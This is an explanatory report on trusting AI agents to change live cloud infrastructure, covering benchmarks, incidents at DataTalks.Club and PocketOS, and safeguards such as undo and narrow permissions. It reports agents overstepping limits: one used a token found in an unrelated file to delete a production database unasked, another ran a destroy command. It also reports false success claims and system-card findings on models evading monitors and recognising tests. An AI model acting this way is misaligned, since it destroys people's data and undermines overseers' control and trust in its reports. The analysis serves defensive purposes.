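The two best models had nearly equal pass rates, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro made fewer than half as many false claims as the other, so a team could not tell from pass rates alone which model's claims were more reliable.

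The agents usually tested their work before they stopped. In every one of these failures, GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro ran a substantial check, but on the wrong target or to a weaker standard than the task required. In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex had to install AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models with less compute. It installed the method's own library, tested it on a tiny artificial model and reported success. The hidden test crashed because the paper's experiment, which adapts a real language model, needs additional software that the agent had not installed.

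All five models ran in the same agent software, and the results might differ in another. The tasks also involve old code and graphics processors that a school's website would not need. But an agent that changes infrastructure also has to choose how to check its work, with less to guide it. Terraform's message that an apply has finished is a convenient check but a weak one. An agent that moved the school's database into a private network could sensibly test that the server still connects, then report success without noticing that the accounts office had lost access.

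### Using an apply as the test

An agent in DeployBench could retry after a failure because the machine existed only for that task. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues deleted every resource after each deployment test, so each of Claude 3.5's attempts, 4.55 on average, started from an empty account. Some of those attempts failed the linter and never reached AWS, but the rest were real deployments that an agent at the school would have made on the live site.

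Nobody resets a live account between attempts, so if the first apply deletes a firewall rule and then fails to add its replacement, the second attempt starts with the site already down. A third attempt might recreate the database, which would clear the error but lose the records, and in the benchmark this would still count as a success at attempt three.

Agents also tend to repeat commands that fail. In Wang and colleagues' trials, agents waited or retried after 41 per cent of failed commands in successful runs and 57 per cent in failed runs. In successful runs, they more often read the logs or changed the command first. Repeating an installation usually does little harm, but repeating an apply with the wrong state file can create a second copy of every resource.

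An agent that mistakenly reports it has finished can also leave work half done. It won't look for what it missed, and a person who reads its report is less likely to check. On a test machine, the hidden test reveals the mistake within minutes, but a mistake in a change to the school's backups may go unnoticed until someone tries to restore one.

### Tasks that start from an empty account

Most of these tasks involve creating new infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues used an AWS account with default quotas and no existing resources, and IaC-Eval's tasks start with no infrastructure. *SWE-InfraBench* starts from existing code, but without running resources, a state file or stored data.

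The benchmarks start with an empty account, where a plan can only create things, so they don't measure how often a model's edit would replace a database, remove a rule that someone opened by hand, or cut off a system that the configuration doesn't mention. Trials of the drift-repair agent NSync did start with deployed projects, but the agent couldn't change anything live.

Testing in an empty AWS account can count a sensible choice as an error. The most common error in DPIaC-Eval, 14.7 per cent of the total, was a template with a blank where AWS needed a value, often the identifier of a network, a subnet or a login key. The researchers think the models assumed that these resources already existed and left the user to fill in the identifiers. In the benchmark, the fix was to have the template create a new network.

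The school's network already exists. An engineer who asked for a new database there would want the model to find out which network the server uses, or to leave that value blank and ask. A model that had learned to pass the benchmark would put the database in a new, separate network. AWS would deploy it successfully, but the server would have no route to the database.

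## What went wrong when AI agents changed live infrastructure?

The benchmarks deploy templates into accounts that contain nothing important. In 2026, agents deleted live systems, and some of the people affected published detailed reports. In the two best-documented cases, the agent sent a valid request that deleted the wrong thing, and nobody had written a faulty configuration.

### The deletion of DataTalks.Club

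DataTalks.Club offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, runs the course platform on AWS and manages it with Terraform, which he also teaches. On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the platform and its database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, gives a timeline, and he added details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

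Grigorev was moving a second project's website to AWS, and Claude Code recommended a separate Terraform setup for it. He added it to the existing setup instead, so that both projects could share a private network and a bastion host (a machine engineers connect through to reach that network). He estimates the saving at 5 to 10 dollars a month. The course platform's development and production systems already shared one state file, so a single command could affect everything.

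Grigorev had also changed laptops, and the state file, which he thought was stored online, was still on the old one. When Claude Code computed a plan on the new laptop, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and proposed creating about a hundred, although the new site needed only five or six. He had set the agent to run commands without asking permission, so it began applying the plan while he was still taking in the number. He stopped it, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

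Grigorev began the clean-up by telling the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to identify the new resources and delete only those. In the interview he recalls telling it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources.

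Claude Code unpacked the archive into its working folder, which replaced the new state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice. The old file was dangerous because it accurately listed the real platform, whereas the new one had listed only the duplicates. *Incident 1424*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, nevertheless describes the old file as outdated.

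The agent then had trouble deleting some resources one at a time. It proposed Terraform's destroy command, saying that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly than the command-line tool. That reasoning had been sound until the state file changed. In the interview, Grigorev remembers the agent complaining instead that deleting things one by one was boring. In both accounts, he thought the suggestion made sense and let the command run. It deleted the network, the database, the servers, the load balancers and the bastion host.

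### How the data came back

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m. The event log showed that AWS had made the latest snapshot, but he couldn't open it because deleting the database had also deleted its automated snapshots.

He had to upgrade his support contract to report a technical fault, and the upgrade added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill. Support staff replied within 40 minutes. They confirmed that the deletion request had covered the snapshots, but found a copy that customers can't see. AWS finished restoring it about 24 hours after the deletion. The restored table of students' answers alone held 1,943,200 rows.

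While he waited, Grigorev was working out how to continue the course then in progress if the loss was permanent, but he expected the records of the older courses to be gone for good.

### Which check would have caught it?

The configuration was fine and would have passed any offline check or trial deployment that night, but the folder contained the wrong state file.

Terraform's first plan did reveal a problem by listing a hundred new resources rather than five or six. The check failed only because the plan could be applied before Grigorev reacted.

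Before the second mistake, Terraform could have listed what the destroy command would delete, but a hurried reader might still have approved the list. The duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals, so both would have had the same names in Terraform and differed only in identifiers and a few details. The length of the list would have been a better clue, because the agent had already deleted many of the duplicates and only a few should have remained.

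A script could have made the comparison without relying on anyone's attention. The agent had used AWS's tool to identify the duplicates, so the script could have rejected any destroy plan containing an identifier that wasn't among theirs. The check would have taken seconds, needed no test account, and worked whichever state file was in the folder.

Grigorev's own changes mostly limit the damage from a future mistake. He turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, and moved the state file to online storage. He also set up a restore test that runs at about 3 a.m. each night. One program builds a new database from that night's backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and another runs a simple query to check that the data are readable. The test then stops the new database, so that he pays only for its storage, and deletes the previous day's copy. He also exports the data to files that neither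 Terraform nor the database controls.

At first he stopped agents from running Terraform at all. By the time of the interview he had given the second project its own Terraform setup, but he kept both projects in one AWS account because he works alone and didn't want the extra administration. An agent with his credentials could probably still reach both.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The database was hosted by Railway, whose own account Google Cloud blocked a month later.

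In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found login details that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that proves a request has permission. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held the production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

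Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says nothing in Railway's process warned him that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Abdelwahab also explains that the deletion was immediate because it went through Railway's API, whereas a volume deleted through the web dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours.

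Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab says that this one had access to the whole account, but that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment. He concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A narrower token would have reached fewer systems, but the limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens restrict where they work, not which operations they allow, so Crane might not have been able to create one that could only manage domains.

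### Conflicting reports of the task and the loss

News reports soon described a different task. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent was optimising infrastructure and misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources". Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, says PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment. Neither version appears in Crane's post, and Abdelwahab's account fits Crane's. The best-supported version is therefore that the agent was working in staging and reached production with a token it had found.

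Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how a deletion meant for staging hit a production volume. Staging and production may have shared the volume, or the agent may have used the wrong identifier.

The reports also disagree about the loss. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent that Saturday helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment system continued to bill some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

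On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reproduced the update in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Jacobs's article still describes the loss of about three months of records as permanent, but Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Railway confirmed the restoration by email to Live Science. The harm was therefore probably a weekend of disruption and a great deal of manual work rather than permanent data loss.

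Crane complained most strongly about the backups. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, which he took to mean that Railway stored them on the same volume. Abdelwahab says the API request also deleted the backups linked to the volume, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He says Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery, but PocketOS couldn't reach it without Railway's help.

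### What a test could have shown PocketOS

A direct request to a provider's API usually has no equivalent of Terraform's plan. Railway's dashboard collects changes for review before they take effect, but the agent's request bypassed that step.

A trial in a throwaway project would have revealed some of what PocketOS didn't know. An engineer could have created a volume, backed it up, deleted it through the API and looked for the backup. Within minutes, they would have seen that the deletion was immediate and that the backup disappeared with the volume. The trial would not have shown that this particular volume held production data. To learn that, the agent would have had to make a read-only request to look up which service was using the volume.

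In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong production volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the request deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and pointed to the documentation. The customer describes the mistake as their own and doesn't mention an agent. Railway changed the API only after the PocketOS case, and API deletions now have a 48-hour delay too.

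### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this reply a confession and presents it as the agent "on the record, in writing". Much of the coverage used the reply as its headline.

The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model answers by generating new text from the conversation so far, which would normally include its instructions, the commands it ran and the question. The answer can describe those accurately, but the model doesn't look up a stored motive. A question that implies wrongdoing can also prompt an apology. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that earlier studies found that agents flatter their users, and Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes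 Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* treats the reply as typical of obsequious chatbots.

Parts of the reply can be checked. The agent did delete a volume without being asked, and Crane says the rules it listed match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. But the main rule it quoted doesn't cover the deletion. That rule prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands", which manage versions of code, whereas the agent deleted a disk through a web request. No outside evidence confirms the agent's claim about guessing, which would explain the deletion.

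Crane's post doesn't include a log of the text the agent generated before it sent the request, which would be better evidence. The evidence in Grigorev's case is slightly stronger because Claude Code gave its reason for using the destroy command beforehand, but he has published two versions of what it said.

### Amazon's Kiro and the AWS interruption

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025. Its unnamed sources said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate an environment.

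Amazon disputed the cause, attributing the interruption to user error. It said the engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to Amazon, the fault affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. The company also said it had since required a second person's review for access to production.

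The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can choose to delete something and wrong permissions can let the deletion succeed. Amazon knows far more than outsiders about what happened, but it sells Kiro and benefits if customers blame the permissions. Neither account covers what Kiro had been asked to do or whether anyone saw a list of changes first, so outsiders can't tell which check would have prevented the deletion.

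Later coverage also made the incident sound bigger. By the time of the PocketOS deletion, Futurism was summarising it as an outage in which Amazon's tool "unexpectedly deleted the entire coding environment", without mentioning the single service affected, the region or Amazon's explanation.

### A deletion by the provider's own agent

In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported that the agent built into Railway's dashboard also deleted a database. By this account, the customer asked the agent to analyse a connection error, and it removed the PostgreSQL database and its disk and set up a new database with an empty disk. The old disk held about 400 megabytes of production data or backups (the post is unclear), and the agent had not copied it first. The customer later marked the thread as solved without saying whether the data was recovered.

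A new, empty database may well accept connections, so the agent might have cleared the error it was asked about.

Abdelwahab writes that Railway's agent asks the user to review every destructive operation before it takes effect. Either the customer approved a change without understanding it, or that safeguard didn't work or didn't yet exist. The only evidence is one short post, which isn't enough to tell which happened.

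### The incidents compared

| Case | What people didn't know beforehand | Would staging or a plan have shown it? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | The agent had replaced the state file with the one for production | Staging, no. A destroy plan, yes, if someone had compared it with the list of duplicates | AWS had a hidden copy of the snapshot |
| PocketOS | The token could delete volumes, the volume held live data, and its backups would go too | A trial deletion would have shown the lost backups, but not whose data the volume held | Railway recovered the data; an old backup kept customers working |
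| AWS and Kiro | By Amazon's account, the engineer's role had too many permissions | The published accounts don't say enough | By Amazon's account, the fault reached one service in one region |
| Railway's own agent | The repair would replace the database | A list of planned changes would have shown the deletion | Nothing that the customer mentions |

In the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the missing facts were about the live account, so better testing of the code would not have revealed them. Drift and the provider's hidden rules tend to surprise even careful engineers, but an engineer could have looked up most of these facts in a few minutes with read-only commands.

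Recovery in both cases depended on a copy the customer didn't know about and couldn't restore alone. Neither founder could have counted on it, because AWS describes such recovery only as possible, and a Railway employee had told the April customer that the deletion was permanent.

### Who was to blame?

Grigorev blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent, handing over decisions he should have kept, and never testing whether he could restore his backups. In the interview, he says Claude isn't to blame for a command he saw and didn't stop. But he notes that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run the destroy command.

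Crane blames the companies that sold him the tools. He points out that PocketOS used what he considered the best model available and had given it explicit safety rules. He quotes Cursor's claim that its guardrails can stop commands that would destroy production environments, and reports that a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious bug in December 2025, after an agent ran commands despite being told not to run any. He argues that written instructions only advise a model, so the provider and the tool must enforce the limits. He left the responsibility of the model's maker for a later article. Tom's Hardware found no public statement on the case from Cursor or Anthropic.

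Crane's critics also have a reasonable case. PocketOS left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. Railway told customers in its documentation that deleting a volume deleted the backups, and the newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. A reader of the Tom's Hardware article asked why anyone would let an agent delete volumes. Crane didn't know he had. Whether that excuses him or is his main failing depends on how much a small company should know about its provider's tokens.

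Railway accepts part of the blame. Abdelwahab says the API should have had the same waiting period as the dashboard, and promises to make the choice of token clearer. He also argues that agents make old designs riskier, because a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift, and tends to keep going after a mistake. The DataTalks.Club case fits that description better than the PocketOS case, since Claude Code went from a careful clean-up to a destroy command, whereas Cursor's agent needed only one request.

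Other vendors would rather redesign the tools. Madden (2026) announces in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the new version of Prisma, a tool for working with databases, has no reset command for an agent to misuse. He has a product to sell, but removing the command does protect against misuse by people as well as agents.

People make the same kind of mistake, as the April thread on Railway's forum shows. But a person who ran into a credential mismatch in staging would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a token, use it without asking, and delete a disk to try to fix the problem. The agent therefore added a new risk. As Amazon says, wrong permissions are dangerous with any tool, but they do more harm when the tool tries things its user wouldn't.

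Much of the dispute comes from looking for one culprit. At PocketOS, the data would have survived if the agent had stopped to ask, if the token had not had access to production, or if the API had delayed the deletion by 48 hours. With a recent backup at another company, the deletion would have been only a nuisance. A different party controlled each of these four safeguards, so each can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented the loss. The delay is the most useful of the four for Railway's other customers, because it protects against any mistaken deletion, whoever makes it, provided someone notices within two days.

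### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

The failure rate can't be calculated because neither the number of failures nor the number of attempts is known. Suppose agents destroyed live data three times in a period. If they made 100,000 changes to live infrastructure in that time, the rate would be about 1 in 33,000, which would worry any team that let an agent make dozens of changes a day. If they made 100 million changes, the rate would be about 1 in 33 million, which would worry almost nobody.

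The count of failures is also incomplete. Grigorev and Crane run small businesses and chose to write publicly about their losses. A large company can often keep such an incident private, and a user who restores a backup in ten minutes has little reason to write about it. If Grigorev had deleted his duplicates successfully, the faulty apply that created them would probably never have become public either.

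Lists of incidents have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database's entry on DataTalks.Club rests on two reports, Grigorev's post and a news article about the same event. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry in the monitor kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Its summary, marked as AI-generated, lists significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery. Anyone counting articles instead of events would count the same deletion many times and get some details wrong.

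Publicity also distorts comparisons between agents and people. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April used the same kind of request as Cursor's agent and also lost production data. The customer's mistake led to a short thread on a support forum, while the agent's made the news around the world.

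## What would justify letting an agent change infrastructure unattended?

Because nobody knows how often agents damage live systems, a team that wants an agent to apply changes by itself needs some other reason to trust it. For application code, the usual reason is that the agent's work passes tests. The limits on testing infrastructure suggest an argument against relying on that reason here:

1. Coding agents earn trust largely by passing tests.
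2. A pass predicts less about an infrastructure release than about a code release.
3. The same pass should therefore earn an agent less trust when it changes infrastructure.

An agent's success with code is therefore a weak reason to give it credentials for a live site. A team can have other evidence that would justify letting an agent act alone.

### What a passed test is worth

As a made-up example, suppose one in ten of an agent's changes contains a serious fault, and tests and offline checks never reject a good change. Out of 1,000 changes to application code, 900 are good and pass. If the tests catch 90 per cent of the faulty ones, 10 of those also pass, so about 1.1 per cent of the changes that pass are faulty (10 out of 910). If the offline checks on 1,000 configuration changes catch only 40 per cent of the faulty ones, 60 of those pass, so about 6.3 per cent of the changes that pass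 are faulty (60 out of 960). At these rates, a configuration change that passes is nearly six times as likely to be faulty as an application change that passes, even though the same agent wrote both.

The comparison may even overstate how well tests work on application code. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer saved the values. It recomputed them on request, which worked only because the benchmark generated them predictably.

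Krentsel and colleagues trace such failures to two gaps. In a requirement gap, the written requirements leave out something people want, such as a database that keeps its data. In a model gap, the tester's model of the live environment differs from the real one. Infrastructure failures come mostly from the model gap, which covers drift, emulator errors and the accounts office's export. Even a formal proof that a program meets its requirements doesn't close this gap, because the proof relies on the same model.

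Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that passing a test predicts less for infrastructure than for application code. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, they argue that the outcome of a cloud task is easier to check than generated code, which needs many tests to cover the paths through a program. This is a fair point about checks made after a change. An agent that has created a database can ask AWS whether it exists, whether it is encrypted and which network it is in, and get exact answers in seconds. But by then any mistaken deletion has already happened, and the agent gets answers only about the resources it asks about. Easy checking afterwards is therefore a good reason to trust agents with changes that a team can reverse, but a poor reason to trust them with changes it can't.

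### Why do companies trust engineers?

Companies let human engineers change production using the same linters, plans and staging environments that agents use, even though human mistakes started the Azure DevOps, Facebook and UniSuper outages. Weak tests alone therefore don't rule out agents, and companies must be relying on something besides tests when they trust a person.

Companies rely partly on people working slowly to limit the damage from infrastructure changes. Suppose one change in 10,000 destroys data, whoever makes it. An engineer who makes 1,000 changes a year would destroy data about once in ten years. An agent that makes 50,000 a year would do so about five times a year, causing fifty times as many losses even though each change is equally safe. Speed helps when the change is a repair, but a fast agent may also make twenty more changes before the harm from one shows up.

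Engineers are also accountable. An engineer who deletes a database has to explain it to colleagues and may lose their job, which is a reason to hesitate. An agent faces no such consequences, so whoever gave it the credentials has to be accountable, even though that person may not have seen the change. Krentsel and colleagues accept that people needn't review every step, but want accountable people to keep authority over consequential decisions.

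The strongest reason to trust a person over an agent on a single change is that the person may know the local history. The engineer who opened the payment port knows why it is open, and somebody who has worked at the school for ten years may remember the export. Krentsel and colleagues argue that we can't assume agents will recover or apply this unwritten knowledge. But a newly hired engineer doesn't have it either, and an experienced one takes it with them when they leave. If the school wrote the reason for each exception next to the rule, an agent could read those reasons before every change, which few people would do.

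Copies of one model also share errors, so one may miss another's mistakes. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 2 per cent of its changes, and a second agent reviewing them misses 10 per cent of the mistakes, 0.2 per cent of changes get through with a fault, provided the two agents' errors are independent. If the reviewer runs on the same model and shares the misunderstanding behind half of the mistakes, 1.1 per cent get through. Krentsel and colleagues make a similar point about reviewers in general, arguing that any number of them can miss an omission if they all work from the same requirements, tests and context. They don't measure how often copies of a model fail together. Engineers share errors too, since they read the same documentation and copy the same examples, but a model's errors can recur at every company that uses it.

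### A person applies every change

The most cautious position is that an agent may write the configuration but a person must apply it. Grigorev adopted this position after he lost the DataTalks.Club platform. According to *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he reviews every plan by hand and runs the commands himself.

Following his rule takes time. If a plan takes three minutes to read, ten plans a day take half an hour, and 200 take ten hours. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *STRATUS* that operations with a person in the loop can hardly keep up with the scale of modern clouds.

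A reviewer who is short of time may approve plans without reading them. If one plan in 1,000 contains a harmful deletion, the reviewer approves 999 harmless plans for each harmful one and learns from them that reading is unnecessary. Reading may not prevent a harmful deletion either, since Grigorev saw the destroy command and let it run.

The school could reduce the burden by requiring approval only for plans that delete or replace something. If five plans in 1,000 do, the reviewer has only five to read and a good reason to read them. Yang and colleagues propose that the agent's interface should also warn about side effects. On Azure, for example, changing a virtual machine from standard to spot destroys it and creates a new one, which a user might not expect. But the agent would apply the other 995 plans without review, so the school needs a reason to think they are safe.

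### Acting alone where undo works

Chen and colleagues built STRATUS, a system that repairs faults in running cloud services without human intervention. It divides the work among four language-model agents. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access, the mitigation agent makes repairs, and the undo agent reverses repairs that make things worse.

To decide which repairs to keep, STRATUS gives the state of the system a severity score:

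severity = *w*₁ × (number of alerts) + *w*₂ × (number of broken service commitments) + *w*₃ × (number of unhealthy machines)

The weights *w* are positive numbers, and the score is infinite if the whole system is down. Before each repair, STRATUS records the state. The mitigation agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS recalculates the score. If it has not risen, the repair stays. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. In one of the paper's examples, a service's score starts at 15, rises to 24 and then 30 during an attempt to install a faulty software image, and returns to 15 after the undo. Under this rule, STRATUS can never finish a repair with a higher score than it started with.

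That guarantee holds only if nothing else changes the system during a repair and the undo restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues use a lock to give one STRATUS agent at a time exclusive access. The lock doesn't cover people, so an engineer at the school who opened a port in the web console during a repair would break the first condition. Terraform's state lock has the same limit, since it doesn't prevent changes made by hand.

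To make undo reliable, STRATUS rejects any action that has no known reversal or replaces it with a reversible one. If the agent tries to delete a file, for instance, the tool moves the file to a backup volume instead. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may not catch every destructive action, and that undoing every change perfectly remains a practical challenge, particularly where a change affects an application's own data or an outside system. For example, restoring a server's old settings doesn't recall an email or refund a card payment.

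The severity score includes only harm that shows up straight away. Suppose an agent frees space by cutting the school's backup retention from 30 days to one. No alert fires, no student gets an error, and every machine stays healthy, so the score stays the same and the rule keeps the change. The guarantee also covers only the states before and after a repair, so students can have worse service during the repair, when the score rises from 15 to 30.

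On AIOpsLab, a benchmark of injected faults in small cloud services, STRATUS with GPT-4o solved 9 of the 13 repair problems, and the best other agent with the same model solved 6. When the researchers limited STRATUS to one attempt per problem, it solved 2. When they allowed repeated attempts but removed undo, it solved 3, because each failed repair left a worse starting point for the next. The sample is tiny, but it supports the idea that undo makes retrying useful as well as safer.

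STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems on ITBench, a similar benchmark. It solved eight of them by restarting failed components, which worked because the injected faults didn't survive a restart. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults such as a wrong setting.

Agents already work on production clouds. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the research, lists four systems with reported production use. One, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in 12 months and cut the time to find the cause by about a quarter. Another, DualLane, had a 7.1 per cent rate of agent-caused errors after more than a year. A team might accept that rate for restarting servers, but not for deleting disks. Every production report came from the operator that built the agent, and the review found no independent replication.

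### Narrow permissions and a clean record

A team can also limit what an agent is allowed to do and loosen the limits as the agent builds a track record. Yang and colleagues propose giving different agents different access rights and keeping an audit trail that links each change to the operation that made it. Krentsel and colleagues recommend refusing every request by default, isolating the most dangerous credentials from agents, and increasing an agent's exposure only as evidence supports it.

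Somebody has to design these permissions, and the provider may not offer a token as narrow as the task. Narrow permissions also fail if the agent can reach broader ones. At PocketOS, the agent ran into an obstacle and found a more powerful token in an unrelated file.

Suppose the school's agent has made 1,000 routine changes without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3 per cent. But that bound applies to the mix of changes in the record, most of which were easy, so the failure rate on harder changes could be higher. The school could count each kind of change separately.

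| Kind of change | Clean changes | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, sizes and other settings | 940 | 0.3 per cent |
| Firewall rules | 55 | 5 per cent |
| Deleting something that holds data | 5 | 45 per cent |

(The last two rows use the exact formula.)

The school's record on deletions does not rule out an agent that gets nearly half of them wrong. To show that at most one deletion in 10,000 goes wrong, the school would need 30,000 clean deletions. Five in every 1,000 changes are deletions, so that would take six million changes, or about 330 years at 50 changes a day.

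Rare failures can also go unnoticed in much larger records. Krentsel and colleagues cite a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic's Claude models attempted security exercises. A partner had misconfigured the test environment, so it had internet access although the instructions said it did not. In three runs, or about one in 47,000, the models got into the production systems of real organisations and treated them as part of the exercise. Someone who checked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 98% chance of finding no breach, and could easily have concluded that the set-up was safe.

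### Which interface should the agent use?

Permissions also determine how an agent reaches the provider. Yang and colleagues compared four ways by building agents that managed virtual machines on Azure through a Python library, the command line, Terraform, or the web portal. The web agent ran on GPT-4o and the others on a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had tuned for Azure. The tasks were to create and update machines and to look up facts such as a machine's address.

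| Interface | Creating | Updating | Looking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 67 per cent | 67 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Command line | 100 per cent | 67 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Terraform | 100 per cent | 33 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Web portal | 33 per cent | 67 per cent | 100 per cent |

The study is a small pilot with models that are now old, and the researchers call their agents preliminary. They suspect that the Terraform agent did badly at updates because the state was too long for the model's input, which is less of a problem for newer models.

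One update required destroying a machine and creating another. The Terraform agent did better than the others because it only had to edit one attribute, and Terraform did the rest. The other agents had to save an image of the old machine first, and failed at that step. The Terraform agent's higher success rate therefore reflects how easy replacement was for it. On a live server, the same edit could lose any data stored only on the old disk, because Terraform builds the new machine from the configuration. An agent that can't save the image at least has a chance to stop at that point.

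A team that lets an agent choose freely between interfaces often can't check a plan before the agent makes a change. Yang and colleagues point out that the team also risks drift when the agent uses the portal to change something that Terraform manages.

### Tests of destructive actions

Developers of language models have begun to test them for accidental destruction. OpenAI describes one such test in the system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report published with the model. The model has to complete a task in an environment where testers have put a user's changes and data in the way. One score measures how well the model avoids overwriting them. The other also requires it to complete the task correctly.

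| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of tasks, Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, overwrote something it shouldn't have in about 17 tasks out of 100 and did the whole job properly in fewer than half. The testers set out to make accidents likely, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary use. Sol also scored slightly lower than the older model at avoiding such overwrites. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions and trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, a team's record with one model doesn't carry over to its successor.

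The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 also deleted users' files in real use, in what OpenAI called a handful of cases. Users had turned on a mode that gives the model full access to the computer. The model tried to change the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder so that it pointed to a temporary folder, and accidentally deleted the real home folder. OpenAI called this extremely rare, but nobody outside the company can calculate the rate without knowing the number of sessions in that mode.

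OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorised target. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions such as losing data. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

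The fall from 48 per cent to zero is too large to be noise in any test of reasonable size. By the 3/*n* rule, though, no failures in 100 runs would still be compatible with a true failure rate of 3 per cent. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's caveats, which now include a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. They also cover evaluation awareness, the possibility that a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

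OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers push it to. A team that judges an agent on its record could therefore mistake misbehaviour that a monitor missed for good behaviour.

All of these figures come from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and none of the tests involves a cloud account with a state file and a live database. More capable models may also not be much more dependable in general. *MatOS* (2026), a paper on agents for materials research, cites a study by Rabanser and colleagues that measured consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

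### Rehearsing in an emulated cloud

An agent could practise deletions where they do no harm. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest training agents in a "cloud gym" made of their emulators, which a language model writes from the provider's documentation. Yang and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, propose that an agent first try several ways to make a change in a test environment. It would then write the one that worked as an explicit program, so that other software can check it against the company's rules before it runs on the live account.

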